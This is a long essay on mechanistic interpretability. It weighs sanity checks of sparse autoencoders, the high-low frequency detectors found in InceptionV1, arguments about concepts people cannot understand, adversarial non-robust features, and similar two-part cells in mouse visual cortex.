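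A larger language model then wrote a short explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder. To score an explanation, the researchers had the model read texts with certain words marked and judge, from the explanation alone, whether those words activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The two versions were easier to tell apart in the smallest models.

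In the randomized networks, many features fired for a single word or part of a word, such as "tasks" or "small". A random network still responds to the same word in a similar way each time, so an autoencoder can recover the word. The language model's explanations sometimes made the features sound much more sophisticated than they were. One feature fired for "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and the model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

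Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average scores had hidden. In the trained models, features in later layers fired for a wider range of words, and some of these broad features still had accurate explanations. In the randomized models, features continued to fire for only one or a few words. The researchers conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that features are learned, not that autoencoders fail to find learned features. Earlier work on chess had found that autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

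In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the autoencoder itself needs to learn much. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some far rarer than others, as they are in practice. All four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. A researcher who relies on such an autoencoder may therefore never see the rare features, even if they choose impartially among the ones it returns.

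Korznikov and colleagues then used real language models, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted version scored 0.87 for interpretability, and the ordinary one scored 0.90. Another test measured whether editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone, for example changing the country the model gives for Paris to Japan while the language it gives remains French. On that test, the restricted version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

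These figures are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem. In the restricted autoencoders, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet that requirement and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to it at the start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted autoencoders could still learn a good deal.

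When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. But in one comparison, the best single feature still identified concepts such as sentiment as accurately as an ordinary autoencoder's best feature, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not a verdict against autoencoders themselves.

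The explanation of high-low frequency detectors used neither autoencoders nor automatic labels, so these failures do not apply directly to it. The same kind of check would still have been useful, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does not report a comparison that applies its visualizations and factorization to an untrained InceptionV1. Such a comparison would probably have supported the explanation, because there is no reason to expect fifteen neurons with random weights to draw on the same two groups of earlier neurons in rotated arrangements.

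### Assumptions built into the tools

Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when it depends on a theory the observer already holds. Results from sparse autoencoders are theory-laden because, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out, the method is built on the assumption that features are linearly accessible. Its training penalty adds the assumption that few features are active at once. An autoencoder returns sparse features along directions whether or not the network computes with such features. Heap and colleagues give the example of a fork in chess, where one knight attacks two pieces. The concept is useful to a player but need not be rare on the board, so a tool designed to find rarely active features could miss it.

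Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that explanations are not arbitrary, because they can be right or wrong about a network's internal computation. In their view, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. Later measurements can therefore refute an explanation suggested by a tool with strong assumptions. Researchers are most at risk of accepting a false explanation when they check it only with the tool that suggested it.

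*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, questions whether AI systems reason through specific processes that people can grasp. The whole approach assumes that they do, but this is "just that: an assumption", they write. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could have been far smaller.

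This argument works better against explaining a whole model than against explaining one part of it. An account of fifteen neurons can be short because they do only a small part of the model's computation. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point that short explanations leave out unusual cases is harder to answer. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who wrote that people looking for an explanation tend to search for general patterns and may overlook exceptions. For the high-low detectors, any exceptions would probably be among the images that activate them weakly, which the researchers examined least.

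The AI Frontiers commentary also argues from the field's record, citing saliency maps, the BERT neuron, and Google DeepMind's 2025 decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. These cases are good reasons to distrust a new result until somebody has tested it. They are weaker evidence that networks contain no processes people can understand, because a poor tool would fail even if such processes existed.

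### The survey that found the detectors

The circuits researchers' best answer to the charge of selection is that they found the high-low frequency detectors without looking for neurons that compare spatial frequencies. Olah's group came across them while classifying all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, a project that grew out of Olah's wish to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network.

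The group sorted neurons with similar features into families. According to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter article about the catalogue, 85% of the neurons in the first layer fall into two families, one for lines and one for contrasting colours. The remaining 15% or so are unclassified, since *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) lists the layer's only other group as "uncategorized". The second layer has seven named families and an uncategorized group.

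By the fifth layer, mixed3b, there are more than a dozen families, and many neurons fit none of them neatly. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting an animal's body parts but also respond to much else. Fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, or about 6%, are high-low frequency detectors.

This is a good answer to the charge that researchers pick easy neurons, at least within the layers the survey covered, because nobody selected the detectors in advance for looking explainable. But the group started with the early layers partly because they are easier to study, since they are close to the input and their circuits are only a few layers deep. Most of the network's neurons are in later layers, which the survey did not cover. A survey of single neurons also misses features spread over several, such as the curve features Gorton later recovered. The group also gave some neurons whole articles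 and many others only a few minutes.

The survey is much weaker evidence against the charge that researchers settle on familiar explanations, because the group sorted neurons into families by looking at images and finding words for them. The group suspected that some families were real, regarded others as just convenient categories, and left open whether the whole classification was somewhat arbitrary.

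A later quantitative check did not fully avoid this problem. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* applied independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent patterns, to the first two layers. The aim was to test whether the method would recover the properties the neurons were expected to respond to, such as the angle and frequency of lines. It recovered all of them. But the paper made no predictions for the uncategorized neurons, and in the second layer it made predictions for only three of the eight groups. The result therefore supports the labels that were already the most plausible but adds no evidence about the doubtful neurons.

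The objection is somewhat weaker for the high-low explanation, because the researchers cannot have started out looking for a pattern they had not thought of. But once somebody has thought of "fine on one side, coarse on the other", they can come to expect it, and in a survey of a thousand neurons there are many chances for a coincidental fit. The better evidence against coincidence is that the description later passed tests with artificial patterns, and that the weights of all fifteen neurons follow one scheme.

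Entezari and Bair (2019) had also reached a similar result using different methods. They wanted to know whether artificial networks contain units that are selective for blur, as the visual cortex of macaques does. They showed AlexNet simple shapes from earlier experiments on animals and used a different visualization technique to see what drove the selective units. One prominent group responded to boundaries where the amount of blur changes. Their result could also reflect what they expected, because they had set out to find blur selectivity. Still, it makes it less likely that only Schubert and colleagues would have seen the contrast between sharp and blurred regions.

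The catalogue also partly answers the charge of selective publication. It includes the neurons that the group could not classify, and readers can look up any neuron and its strongest connections instead of relying on the group's examples. The detailed studies are less reassuring. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does not say how many other families the group examined as closely without reaching an explanation. That number matters because finding out how often the method works requires success rates on neurons chosen in advance.

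## The objection that networks use concepts people cannot understand

Even if the account of the high-low frequency detectors is right in every detail, and nobody had imagined such neurons before, a critic can reply that they are the wrong kind of counterexample. They detect fine detail on one side and coarse content on the other, and people had both ideas long before anyone trained a neural network. The neurons were surprising because nobody had thought of combining the two, but the combination isn't hard to grasp. The more serious danger, on this view, is that networks depend on concepts that people can't grasp at all.

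This objection matters most to people who want an explanation so they can check a system. If a network has a thousand features that people can describe, but its important outputs depend on ten that they can't, a list of the thousand could look nearly complete and still omit those ten. Finding more features like the high-low frequency detectors would lengthen the list, but the ten would still be missing.

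### Machine concepts and human concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the problem in terms of sets. C_M contains the concepts a machine can use, and C_H contains those its human interpreter understands. If C_M is a subset of C_H, the interpreter already understands every concept in the machine's computation. Otherwise, the interpreter lacks some of the machine's concepts but may be able to learn many of them with effort or a good explanation. The alien concepts, C_A, are the missing concepts that matter to the computation and that nobody could learn.

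Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that C_A is neither large nor important. In its strong form, the conjecture is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. People may use memory devices, cognitive tools and as much time as they need, so a concept isn't alien merely because nobody can hold it in mind unaided.

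They argue that interpretability research needs at least the weak form of the principle, and that a convincing case against it should make researchers reconsider their direction. But they give no argument that the principle is true, and the field's need for it isn't evidence that it is.

The nearest thing to support is an analogy with computation, taken from the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps minds above some threshold can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. But simulating something is much easier than understanding it. With enough time, a person could do all of InceptionV1's arithmetic by hand and correctly identify a dog's breed without understanding why the calculation gave that answer.

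The principle is also hard to test. It covers only intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Until someone does, a defender could dismiss any incomprehensible system as belonging to a higher class. The weak form also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained, but an explanation could account for most of the variance and still miss rare but important behaviour. And when researchers can't explain a feature, they can't easily tell whether it is alien or they just haven't worked on it long enough.

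### Olah's curve

According to an older conjecture, the danger depends on how capable a model is. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described Olah's thinking in a 2019 post, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation of Olah's views, though Olah called it "pretty accurate" in a comment.

The post includes a curve showing how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable. It starts high, with simple models such as linear regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient that anyone can read. It then falls, because somewhat larger models lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As capacity grows further, the concepts become clearer and the curve rises. Around human-level performance it falls again, because the concepts, though still clear, become increasingly alien.

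The evidence for all this was thin. Olah had found that more powerful models tended to have clearer concepts. The post's example is InceptionV1, which was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. That comparison covers only the rising part of the curve, and the final fall was a guess.

Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, thought the evidence was weak even for the rise. Image classifiers seemed to use concepts close to human ones, but Filan thought it hard to reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how the networks construct them. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover. Neuroscientists, for example, struggle to identify people's ordinary concepts from the wiring of their brains.

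Later measurements also cast doubt on the predicted rise in interpretability. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used more than 130,000 human responses to measure how well people could interpret 767 units in nine vision models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret, and the newest models seemed harder to interpret than older ones. However, the study measured individual units, so a large model might still have clear concepts spread over many of them.

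*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared 84 networks with people on which parts of an image they rely on and how they use them. The more accurate networks were less like people. This is evidence that the networks use different strategies, but not that people can't understand those strategies. The paper also describes a training method that improved both accuracy and the match with people, so networks don't have to become less like people to become more accurate.

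As for the curve's final fall, someone asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would sit on the curve. Olah offered only "wild speculation", but thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack. Olah hoped that people could understand them with effort, and expected later abstractions to "take more and more effort to understand". So "alien" in Olah's sense is a matter of degree, and much of what it covers would count as hard to describe rather than alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. Hubinger thought that the fall might disappear if AI helped the human interpreter.

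### Predictive patterns that people do not see

The main experimental support for the objection comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. For example, a network may correctly recognize a dog, then call it a cat after tiny changes to the pixels. Many researchers had treated such errors as flaws in the network that better training might remove.

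Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes often exploit patterns that really do help to classify images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero and its variance is one. For a task with two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

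average of y · f(x) > 0

so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives an opponent who may add any small change δ to each image:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor an animal's ears over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well.

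To test whether such features exist in real photographs, they started with a normally trained classifier. For each training image, they chose a new category, adjusted the pixels slightly until the classifier put the image in that category, and changed the label to match. To a person, the photographs still looked normal but had the wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on only these altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

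They chose the new category at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that all the dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and from a version of ImageNet with fewer categories.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
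| Altered, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the more striking test, because everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from these images what dogs look like would label the test dogs as cats, and would score below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The network instead scored 43.7%. The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and predict their true categories.

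Different networks seem to pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues used one network to make a relabelled dataset, then trained networks of five other designs on it. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the dataset.

Distill also invited other researchers to examine the results in a public discussion, which Olah edited with help from Ludwig Schubert, later the first author of *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran each independently replicated the relabelling experiment, though both had been sceptical.

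Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". This bears directly on the circuits method, because an explanation that mentions only ears and tails would leave out part of what the network uses. The researchers proposed changing the training so that the network learns features people recognize.

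But the experiment shows only that people don't *notice* these patterns, not that they can't understand them. People can't see infrared light, but they understand it well enough to build cameras for it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss the patterns because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't grasp patterns spread across the whole image. Better instruments would solve the first problem, so only the second would make the patterns candidates for alien concepts.

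### What the invisible patterns might be

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested another explanation of the result, that the small alterations might slightly strengthen ordinary, robust features and the new network might learn from those. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the randomly relabelled images, it scored 23.5% on the normal CIFAR-10 test, so robust features account for some of that result. After training on images relabelled by the fixed rule, it scored 6.8%, below the 10% expected by chance. The fixed-rule experiment is therefore still good evidence for non-robust features.

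In a second reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh asked what such features might look like. To keep the mathematics manageable, Goh considered only linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values, and the task of telling trucks from frogs. For a linear feature, robust usefulness splits into two terms:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε × fragility

Here ε is the largest change an opponent may make, and fragility measures how far each unit of change can move the feature, relative to the feature's normal variation. When Goh broke the images down into a standard set of basic patterns, the finer patterns were more fragile and less useful, and no single pattern was both very useful and very fragile.

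Goh then built such features by combining the basic patterns. One construction adds up many fragile patterns that are each nearly useless. In an invented example, 100 such patterns are uncorrelated with one another, and each has a correlation of 0.05 with the label. Their sum has an average agreement with the label of 100 × 0.05 = 5 and a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so its correlation with the label is 0.5, ten times that of any one pattern. But an opponent can reduce the average agreement to zero by shifting every pattern against the label by a twentieth of its standard deviation.

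The other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although neither part does on its own. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allows this, but replied that such mixtures can't explain the fixed-rule result. This is because the alterations would flip only the useless part, so the network would learn to link the useful part with the wrong label.

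The sum of weak patterns is the more interesting case for the worry about alien concepts. It is easy to understand how it works, since it adds up many pieces of weak evidence. But the pattern it detects has no name, and a picture of it might look like noise, which makes it hard to describe but not alien. Goh found it in a linear model, though, and a deep network's non-robust features may be more complicated.

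Other work has made the patterns look less mysterious. In the Distill discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer described networks that learn to classify images from their high-frequency content alone, even when that content looks meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns closely tied to features people recognize, and that these non-robust features may be easier to interpret than the alterations suggest. It also describes others that respond to accidental patterns in the dataset.

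Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the patterns are useful beyond the kind of training that produced them. They extracted robust and non-robust features from networks trained on labelled images and made a dataset of each. They then trained new networks on each dataset in four ways, one using labels and the others using tasks such as filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They used a simple classifier to measure how much the networks had learned, as a fraction of what the same training achieved with natural images.

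On CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 0.67 and 0.13. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one kind of training than real features of the images. This makes it less likely that networks have learned something deep about dogs that people overlook. But if a network uses shortcuts, a faithful explanation of its circuits still has to include them.

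Some adversarial examples may not involve unfamiliar features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that fool only one network, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this because they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, traced others to overlapping directions. If v_j is the direction for feature j and a_j is its strength, a later part of the network that reads off feature j receives

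a_j + Σ aᵢ (v_j · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. In normal images few features are active, so the sum stays small. An opponent can nudge many features slightly in whichever directions make the overlaps add up. The alteration looks like noise, although every feature involved may be perfectly familiar.

In small networks that had to store features this way, the attacks found by a standard algorithm closely matched those the formula predicts, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. When separately trained networks arranged their features alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the formula does not by itself establish superposition as the cause, and that the evidence from deeper networks is correlational. Stevinson and colleagues present their mechanism as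 an addition to the account of Ilyas and colleagues, not a replacement for it.

This work offers several understandable candidates for the invisible patterns, but it does not identify the particular patterns the fixed-rule network used to reach 43.7% accuracy. Until someone does, Ilyas and colleagues' result is good evidence that networks use a lot that a human-sounding explanation would omit, but only weak evidence that any of it is beyond human understanding.

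### Computation that may not consist of features

Even if every feature were understandable, a catalogue of features might not explain the network. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has criticized what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, that everything a network represents is a direction in its activations and each direction stands for one simple concept that people can understand in isolation. If this were true, a large enough catalogue would describe the network completely. Smith thinks there is good evidence for a weaker version, that networks represent *many* things as directions, but finding more such directions doesn't establish the strong version.

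A program might repeat a step five times and keep count of the repetitions. The program needs the count, but the count is not a property of the input, so a researcher who looked only at which inputs go with which counts might never work out what it was for. A network could contain similar internal variables, which would make sense only to someone who already understood the algorithm they belong to. Researchers using the circuits method usually work in the opposite order, identifying the features first.

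Smith's other argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player can know how knights move without having an explicit mental representation of the rule. If using knowledge always meant consulting a representation of it, the player would also need to know how to use that representation, which would require another representation, and so on without end. At some point the system must simply behave in the right way. Smith calls such knowledge tacit and suggests that parts of a network's computation may be similar, with circuits that produce the right behavior even though no feature represents the knowledge involved.

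The chess program AlphaZero, for example, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it chooses one move because hundreds of lines of play came out slightly better, there may be no place in the system that represents the reason. The example is a little too convenient, because people wrote AlphaZero's search as a separate procedure, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model's weights. It also shows that people can understand tacit knowledge, since chess programmers know how the search works. Smith's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that features are the basic units of networks than to the hope of understanding networks.

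### What the high-low frequency detectors bear on

The detectors are one case in which people were able to learn a concept that a machine used and that they had not yet thought of. It was an easy case, because people already had the idea of spatial frequency. The detectors provide no estimate of how many such concepts there are, so they give little support to either form of Explanatory Optimism.

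These detectors offer little support for Olah's curve. AlexNet, the weaker network, has the same family of detectors as InceptionV1, built from the same two components, so its concept does not look noticeably more confused, at least for this feature. Neither network can provide evidence about what happens beyond human-level performance.

Smith complains that saying "it has an Arabic feature" to explain how a network recognizes Arabic only postpones the explanation. The account of the high-low detectors explains more, since it traces them back through the weights to neurons for fine and coarse texture. But each detector is a single neuron that responds to a property of the image, and Smith already accepts cases of that kind.

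Non-robust features are the hardest of these problems to set aside because they may affect the detectors themselves. To work out what the neurons detect, the researchers used images in which people can see the contrast in spatial frequency. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports no test of whether changes too small to see can also make the neurons fire. If they can, "a contrast in spatial frequency" would be a correct but incomplete description of what the neurons detect.

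## Whether the detectors were unintuitive at all

The counterexample works only if the detectors were unintuitive, and Schubert and colleagues, who proposed it, were unsure that they were. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* ends by asking whether the feature "isn't so unnatural after all", since it kept turning up in different networks. Photographers have a word, bokeh, for the look of an out-of-focus background. Virtual reality designers also know about blur, because it can help users judge depth but can cause nausea when handled badly. The paper suggests that natural and artificial vision systems may commonly use spatial frequency as one more cue.

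These remarks treat two properties of a feature as one. A feature is natural if it is so useful for seeing that many vision systems develop it, and expected if someone would have listed it before looking. Recurrence across networks is evidence that the detectors are natural, but not that anyone expected them. Bokeh is more relevant, because it shows that people had noticed the contrast between sharp and blurred regions. But admiring a blurred background is not the same as predicting a neuron that fires for fine detail on the left and coarse content on the right.

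### What people knew beforehand

Olah reported in 2023 that he had asked several neuroscientists about such neurons and none had seen them. This is only weak evidence that the detectors were unexpected, because the inquiry was informal and the neuroscientists might have been able to imagine such a neuron without having seen one. They had also had little chance to see one. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* that earlier studies of how much variation a neuron tolerates mostly used simple patterns such as stripes, or familiar categories such as faces. Uniform stripes have only one spatial frequency per image, so they will not reveal a neuron that needs two frequencies in the same image to respond.

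Some related findings had already been published. Neuroscientists knew of blur-selective neurons in macaques, which had prompted Entezari and Bair's search in AlexNet. *Texture-defined objects influence responses of blowfly motion-sensitive neurons under natural dynamical conditions* reports that some blowfly neurons respond to an object that differs from its background only in spatial frequency, provided the object has the finer texture. With the right pair of textures, the object raised the response by more than 40% of the cells' maximum. These cells respond to motion, so they are at best loosely analogous to the high-low detectors.

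People also use this cue. Ding and colleagues cite 1986 work by Klymenko and Weisstein, which found that differences in spatial frequency can affect which part of a picture people see as the object and which as the background. People often see the region with finer detail as the object.

A well-read vision scientist in 2019 could therefore have guessed that a network might use differences in spatial frequency to find objects. It would have taken a further step to predict a family of neurons early in the network that each detect this difference in one direction.

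### Two-part cells in the mouse

Schubert and colleagues were only guessing in 2021 when they suggested that natural vision uses the same cue. Ding and colleagues have since found something similar in the mouse primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of the cortex to process images. According to the University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026), textbooks describe two main types of neuron there, both of which detect differences in brightness. Simple cells respond to an edge between light and dark at an exact position. Complex cells respond to an edge of the right orientation anywhere in their receptive field, the part of the scene that can affect them.

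Ding and colleagues looked for other types by alternating between living mice and a computer model, a procedure called an inception loop. On the first day, they showed an awake mouse 5,100 photographs for half a second each and used a microscope to record thousands of neurons that glow when active. Overnight, they trained a group of small convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image, and used this "digital twin" to design new images for particular neurons. On the second day, they showed the same mouse the new images and recorded the same neurons.

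The researchers tested the model on photographs they had not used to train it. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71. This figure is adjusted for the neurons' own variability, so the best any model could achieve is about 1.

The design step is a form of feature visualization with a reward for variety. After finding the image that the model predicts will excite a neuron most, the procedure makes 20 varied ones by minimizing

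average of max(0.85 − rᵢ / r_best, 0) − λ × (distance between the two most similar images)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, r_best is the predicted response to the best image, and λ sets the weight given to variety. The first term falls to zero once every image reaches 85% of the best response, after which the procedure can improve the objective only by making the images more different from one another. Any feature the 20 images still share is probably necessary for a strong response, and the neuron responds strongly despite the differences between them.

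For many neurons, one part of the receptive field contained the same pattern in all 20 images, while the other part contained a different piece of the same texture in each image. Ding and colleagues call this a bipartite receptive field.

In the main second-day test, on 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images evoked 75% of the response to the best image, somewhat below the model's target of 85%. To test whether their two-part description captured what drove the neurons' responses, the researchers built new images from the description alone, copying the fixed part from the best image and filling the variable part with random pieces of a texture. For comparison, they also built images in which one texture filled the whole receptive field. In the living mice, the two-part images evoked 86% of the response to the original varied images, and the single-texture images only 31%.

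The two parts also tended to differ in spatial frequency. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons, about 77% preferred finer detail in the variable part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the reverse. To test whether this difference could help find objects, the researchers took photographs of birds and replaced the bird and its background with stripes, keeping the outline. According to the model, 99.1% of the neurons responded most to an image that contained a boundary. The stripes on either side of that boundary differed only in spatial frequency for 39.2% of all neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. The variable part tended to line up with the finer stripes, whether they filled the bird or the background. The high-low detectors in InceptionV1 are similar in this respect, since they respond to a change of texture even where no object ends.

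### Why the recordings from living mice matter

This evidence may be circular. The model of the mouse is a convolutional network, the kind of network in which researchers first found high-low frequency detectors, and it was trained on photographs from ImageNet, as InceptionV1 was. Images designed with such a model might reflect what convolutional networks tend to learn instead of what mouse neurons detect.

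The second day of recording guards against this. If the two-part pattern had existed only in the model, real neurons would not be expected to respond to it almost three times as strongly as to a single texture. Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, made the same point in the University of Göttingen press release, saying that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model".

As a second check, the researchers simulated 60 simple cells and 60 complex cells, trained the same kind of model on their responses, and ran the same analysis. The simulated cells showed almost no difference in preferred frequency between the two parts, and most responded best to uniform stripes with no boundary. So the method doesn't find a frequency contrast in every cell.

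These checks support the two-part structure better than they support the role of spatial frequency. The researchers ran the test with striped birds only in the model. They also used only the model for another test, in which they filled one part of the receptive field with pieces of photographs and measured how the predicted response changed with the frequency of the pieces. The typical correlations had the expected signs but were weak, at −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the variable part. Most of the images shown to the living mice probably contained a finer and a coarser region, but Ding and colleagues report no live experiment that changed only the frequency. Schubert and colleagues came close to doing that in the network with their artificial patterns, so the evidence about frequency is better for the network than for the mouse.

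### How close the resemblance is

Ding and colleagues themselves write that the mouse cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors and that brains and networks may share this way of finding boundaries. In the abstract of a preprint of the same study, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), they went further and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system. The abstract of the published version omits that phrase. The more cautious wording seems right, because the mouse cells differ from the detectors in several ways.

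A high-low detector in InceptionV1 combines general signals for fine and coarse texture, so many different patterns will excite it. The mouse cells are more selective, because each depends on particular content as well as on a contrast between fine and coarse. Replacing the fixed part with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55% of its previous level. Replacing the texture in the variable part with one that suited another neuron reduced it to 74%.

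The high-low detectors are also a small, fairly distinct family. The mouse neurons, by contrast, range continuously from cells that tolerate almost no variation to cells that tolerate a great deal. They tend to prefer finer detail in one part, but about a fifth of them do not clearly show this preference.

Finally, nobody knows whether the mouse's brain computes the contrast as InceptionV1 does. Ding and colleagues examined some of the wiring, using a dataset that combines recordings of neurons with a detailed map of their connections. In the 706 connected pairs that 19 neurons formed with others in V1, the receiving neuron tolerated more variation, on average, than the sending one. This fits the old idea that the brain builds tolerant cells out of less tolerant ones, but it does not explain how a cell acquires its two parts. The researchers hope to study this once the map is more complete.

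### What a shared feature implies

The mouse result can be read as weakening the counterexample. If mammals have a version of the feature, it was less foreign than it seemed, and perhaps the circuits method works only on features that networks share with animals. Researchers may even have found "fine on one side, coarse on the other" easy to understand because their own visual systems use it. In that case, the detectors would be weak evidence that the method can explain features no animal has.

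The other reading is that the detectors were unintuitive. Olah and colleagues described them in March 2020, three years before the first version of the mouse preprint, and did not get the idea from neuroscience, as they could have done with curve detectors. People also can't inspect their own visual cortex, so having a feature there doesn't mean they have the concept of it. Most people in the water-pouring experiment denied an ability that listeners turned out to have, and people could likewise have used spatial frequency to pick out objects all their lives without thinking of it.

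I think both readings are right, because they concern different senses of "unintuitive". The mouse cells are evidence that the feature is not alien, but nobody had claimed it was. The original argument required only that the feature was unexpected, and the order of discovery is evidence of that. Entezari and Bair's work does narrow the gap between what people expected and what the network contained, even though the group that found the detectors had not predicted them.

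### Hindsight, and how to measure surprise

Everyone who now judges whether the detectors were intuitive already knows what they do. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Olah and colleagues described a similar shift in their own view. The detectors that had confused them seemed "simple and elegant" in retrospect, and they wrote that most neurons that start out mysterious turn out to be doing "something quite natural".

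This makes the worry hard to test. A good explanation makes a feature easier to grasp, so if critics call a feature unintuitive only when it still seems strange after it has been explained, the circuits method can never produce a counterexample. Reports of surprise are no better as a test, because the researchers wrote them after they had explained the features, and an unexpected discovery makes a better story.

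It would be fairer to measure surprise beforehand. Before anyone examines a layer, researchers could ask vision scientists, and people who build networks, to write down the features they expect to find there and how likely they think each one is. Somebody else would keep the lists until the survey of the layer was finished. If a forecaster gave a feature the probability p, its surprise for that person could be measured in bits as

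surprise = −log₂ p

A feature rated at 50% would score 1 bit, and one rated at 1% would score about 6.6 bits. Most of the interesting features would probably not appear on any list, so the organizers would have to decide in advance what probability to assign them. They would also need a rule for vague entries. "Something to do with texture" should not count as a prediction of high-low frequency detectors, but "boundaries where the amount of blur changes" perhaps should.

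A more lenient test would give people short descriptions of features, some from the layer and some from elsewhere in the network, and ask which belong to the layer. People would only have to recognize a plausible feature, not think of it themselves. I suspect high-low frequency detectors would look surprising on the written lists and much less so on this test, because people who have read the description can easily see why such a neuron might be useful. Researchers could still run the lenient test on InceptionV1 with people who have never read about its neurons, but they would have to collect written predictions for a network nobody has catalogued.

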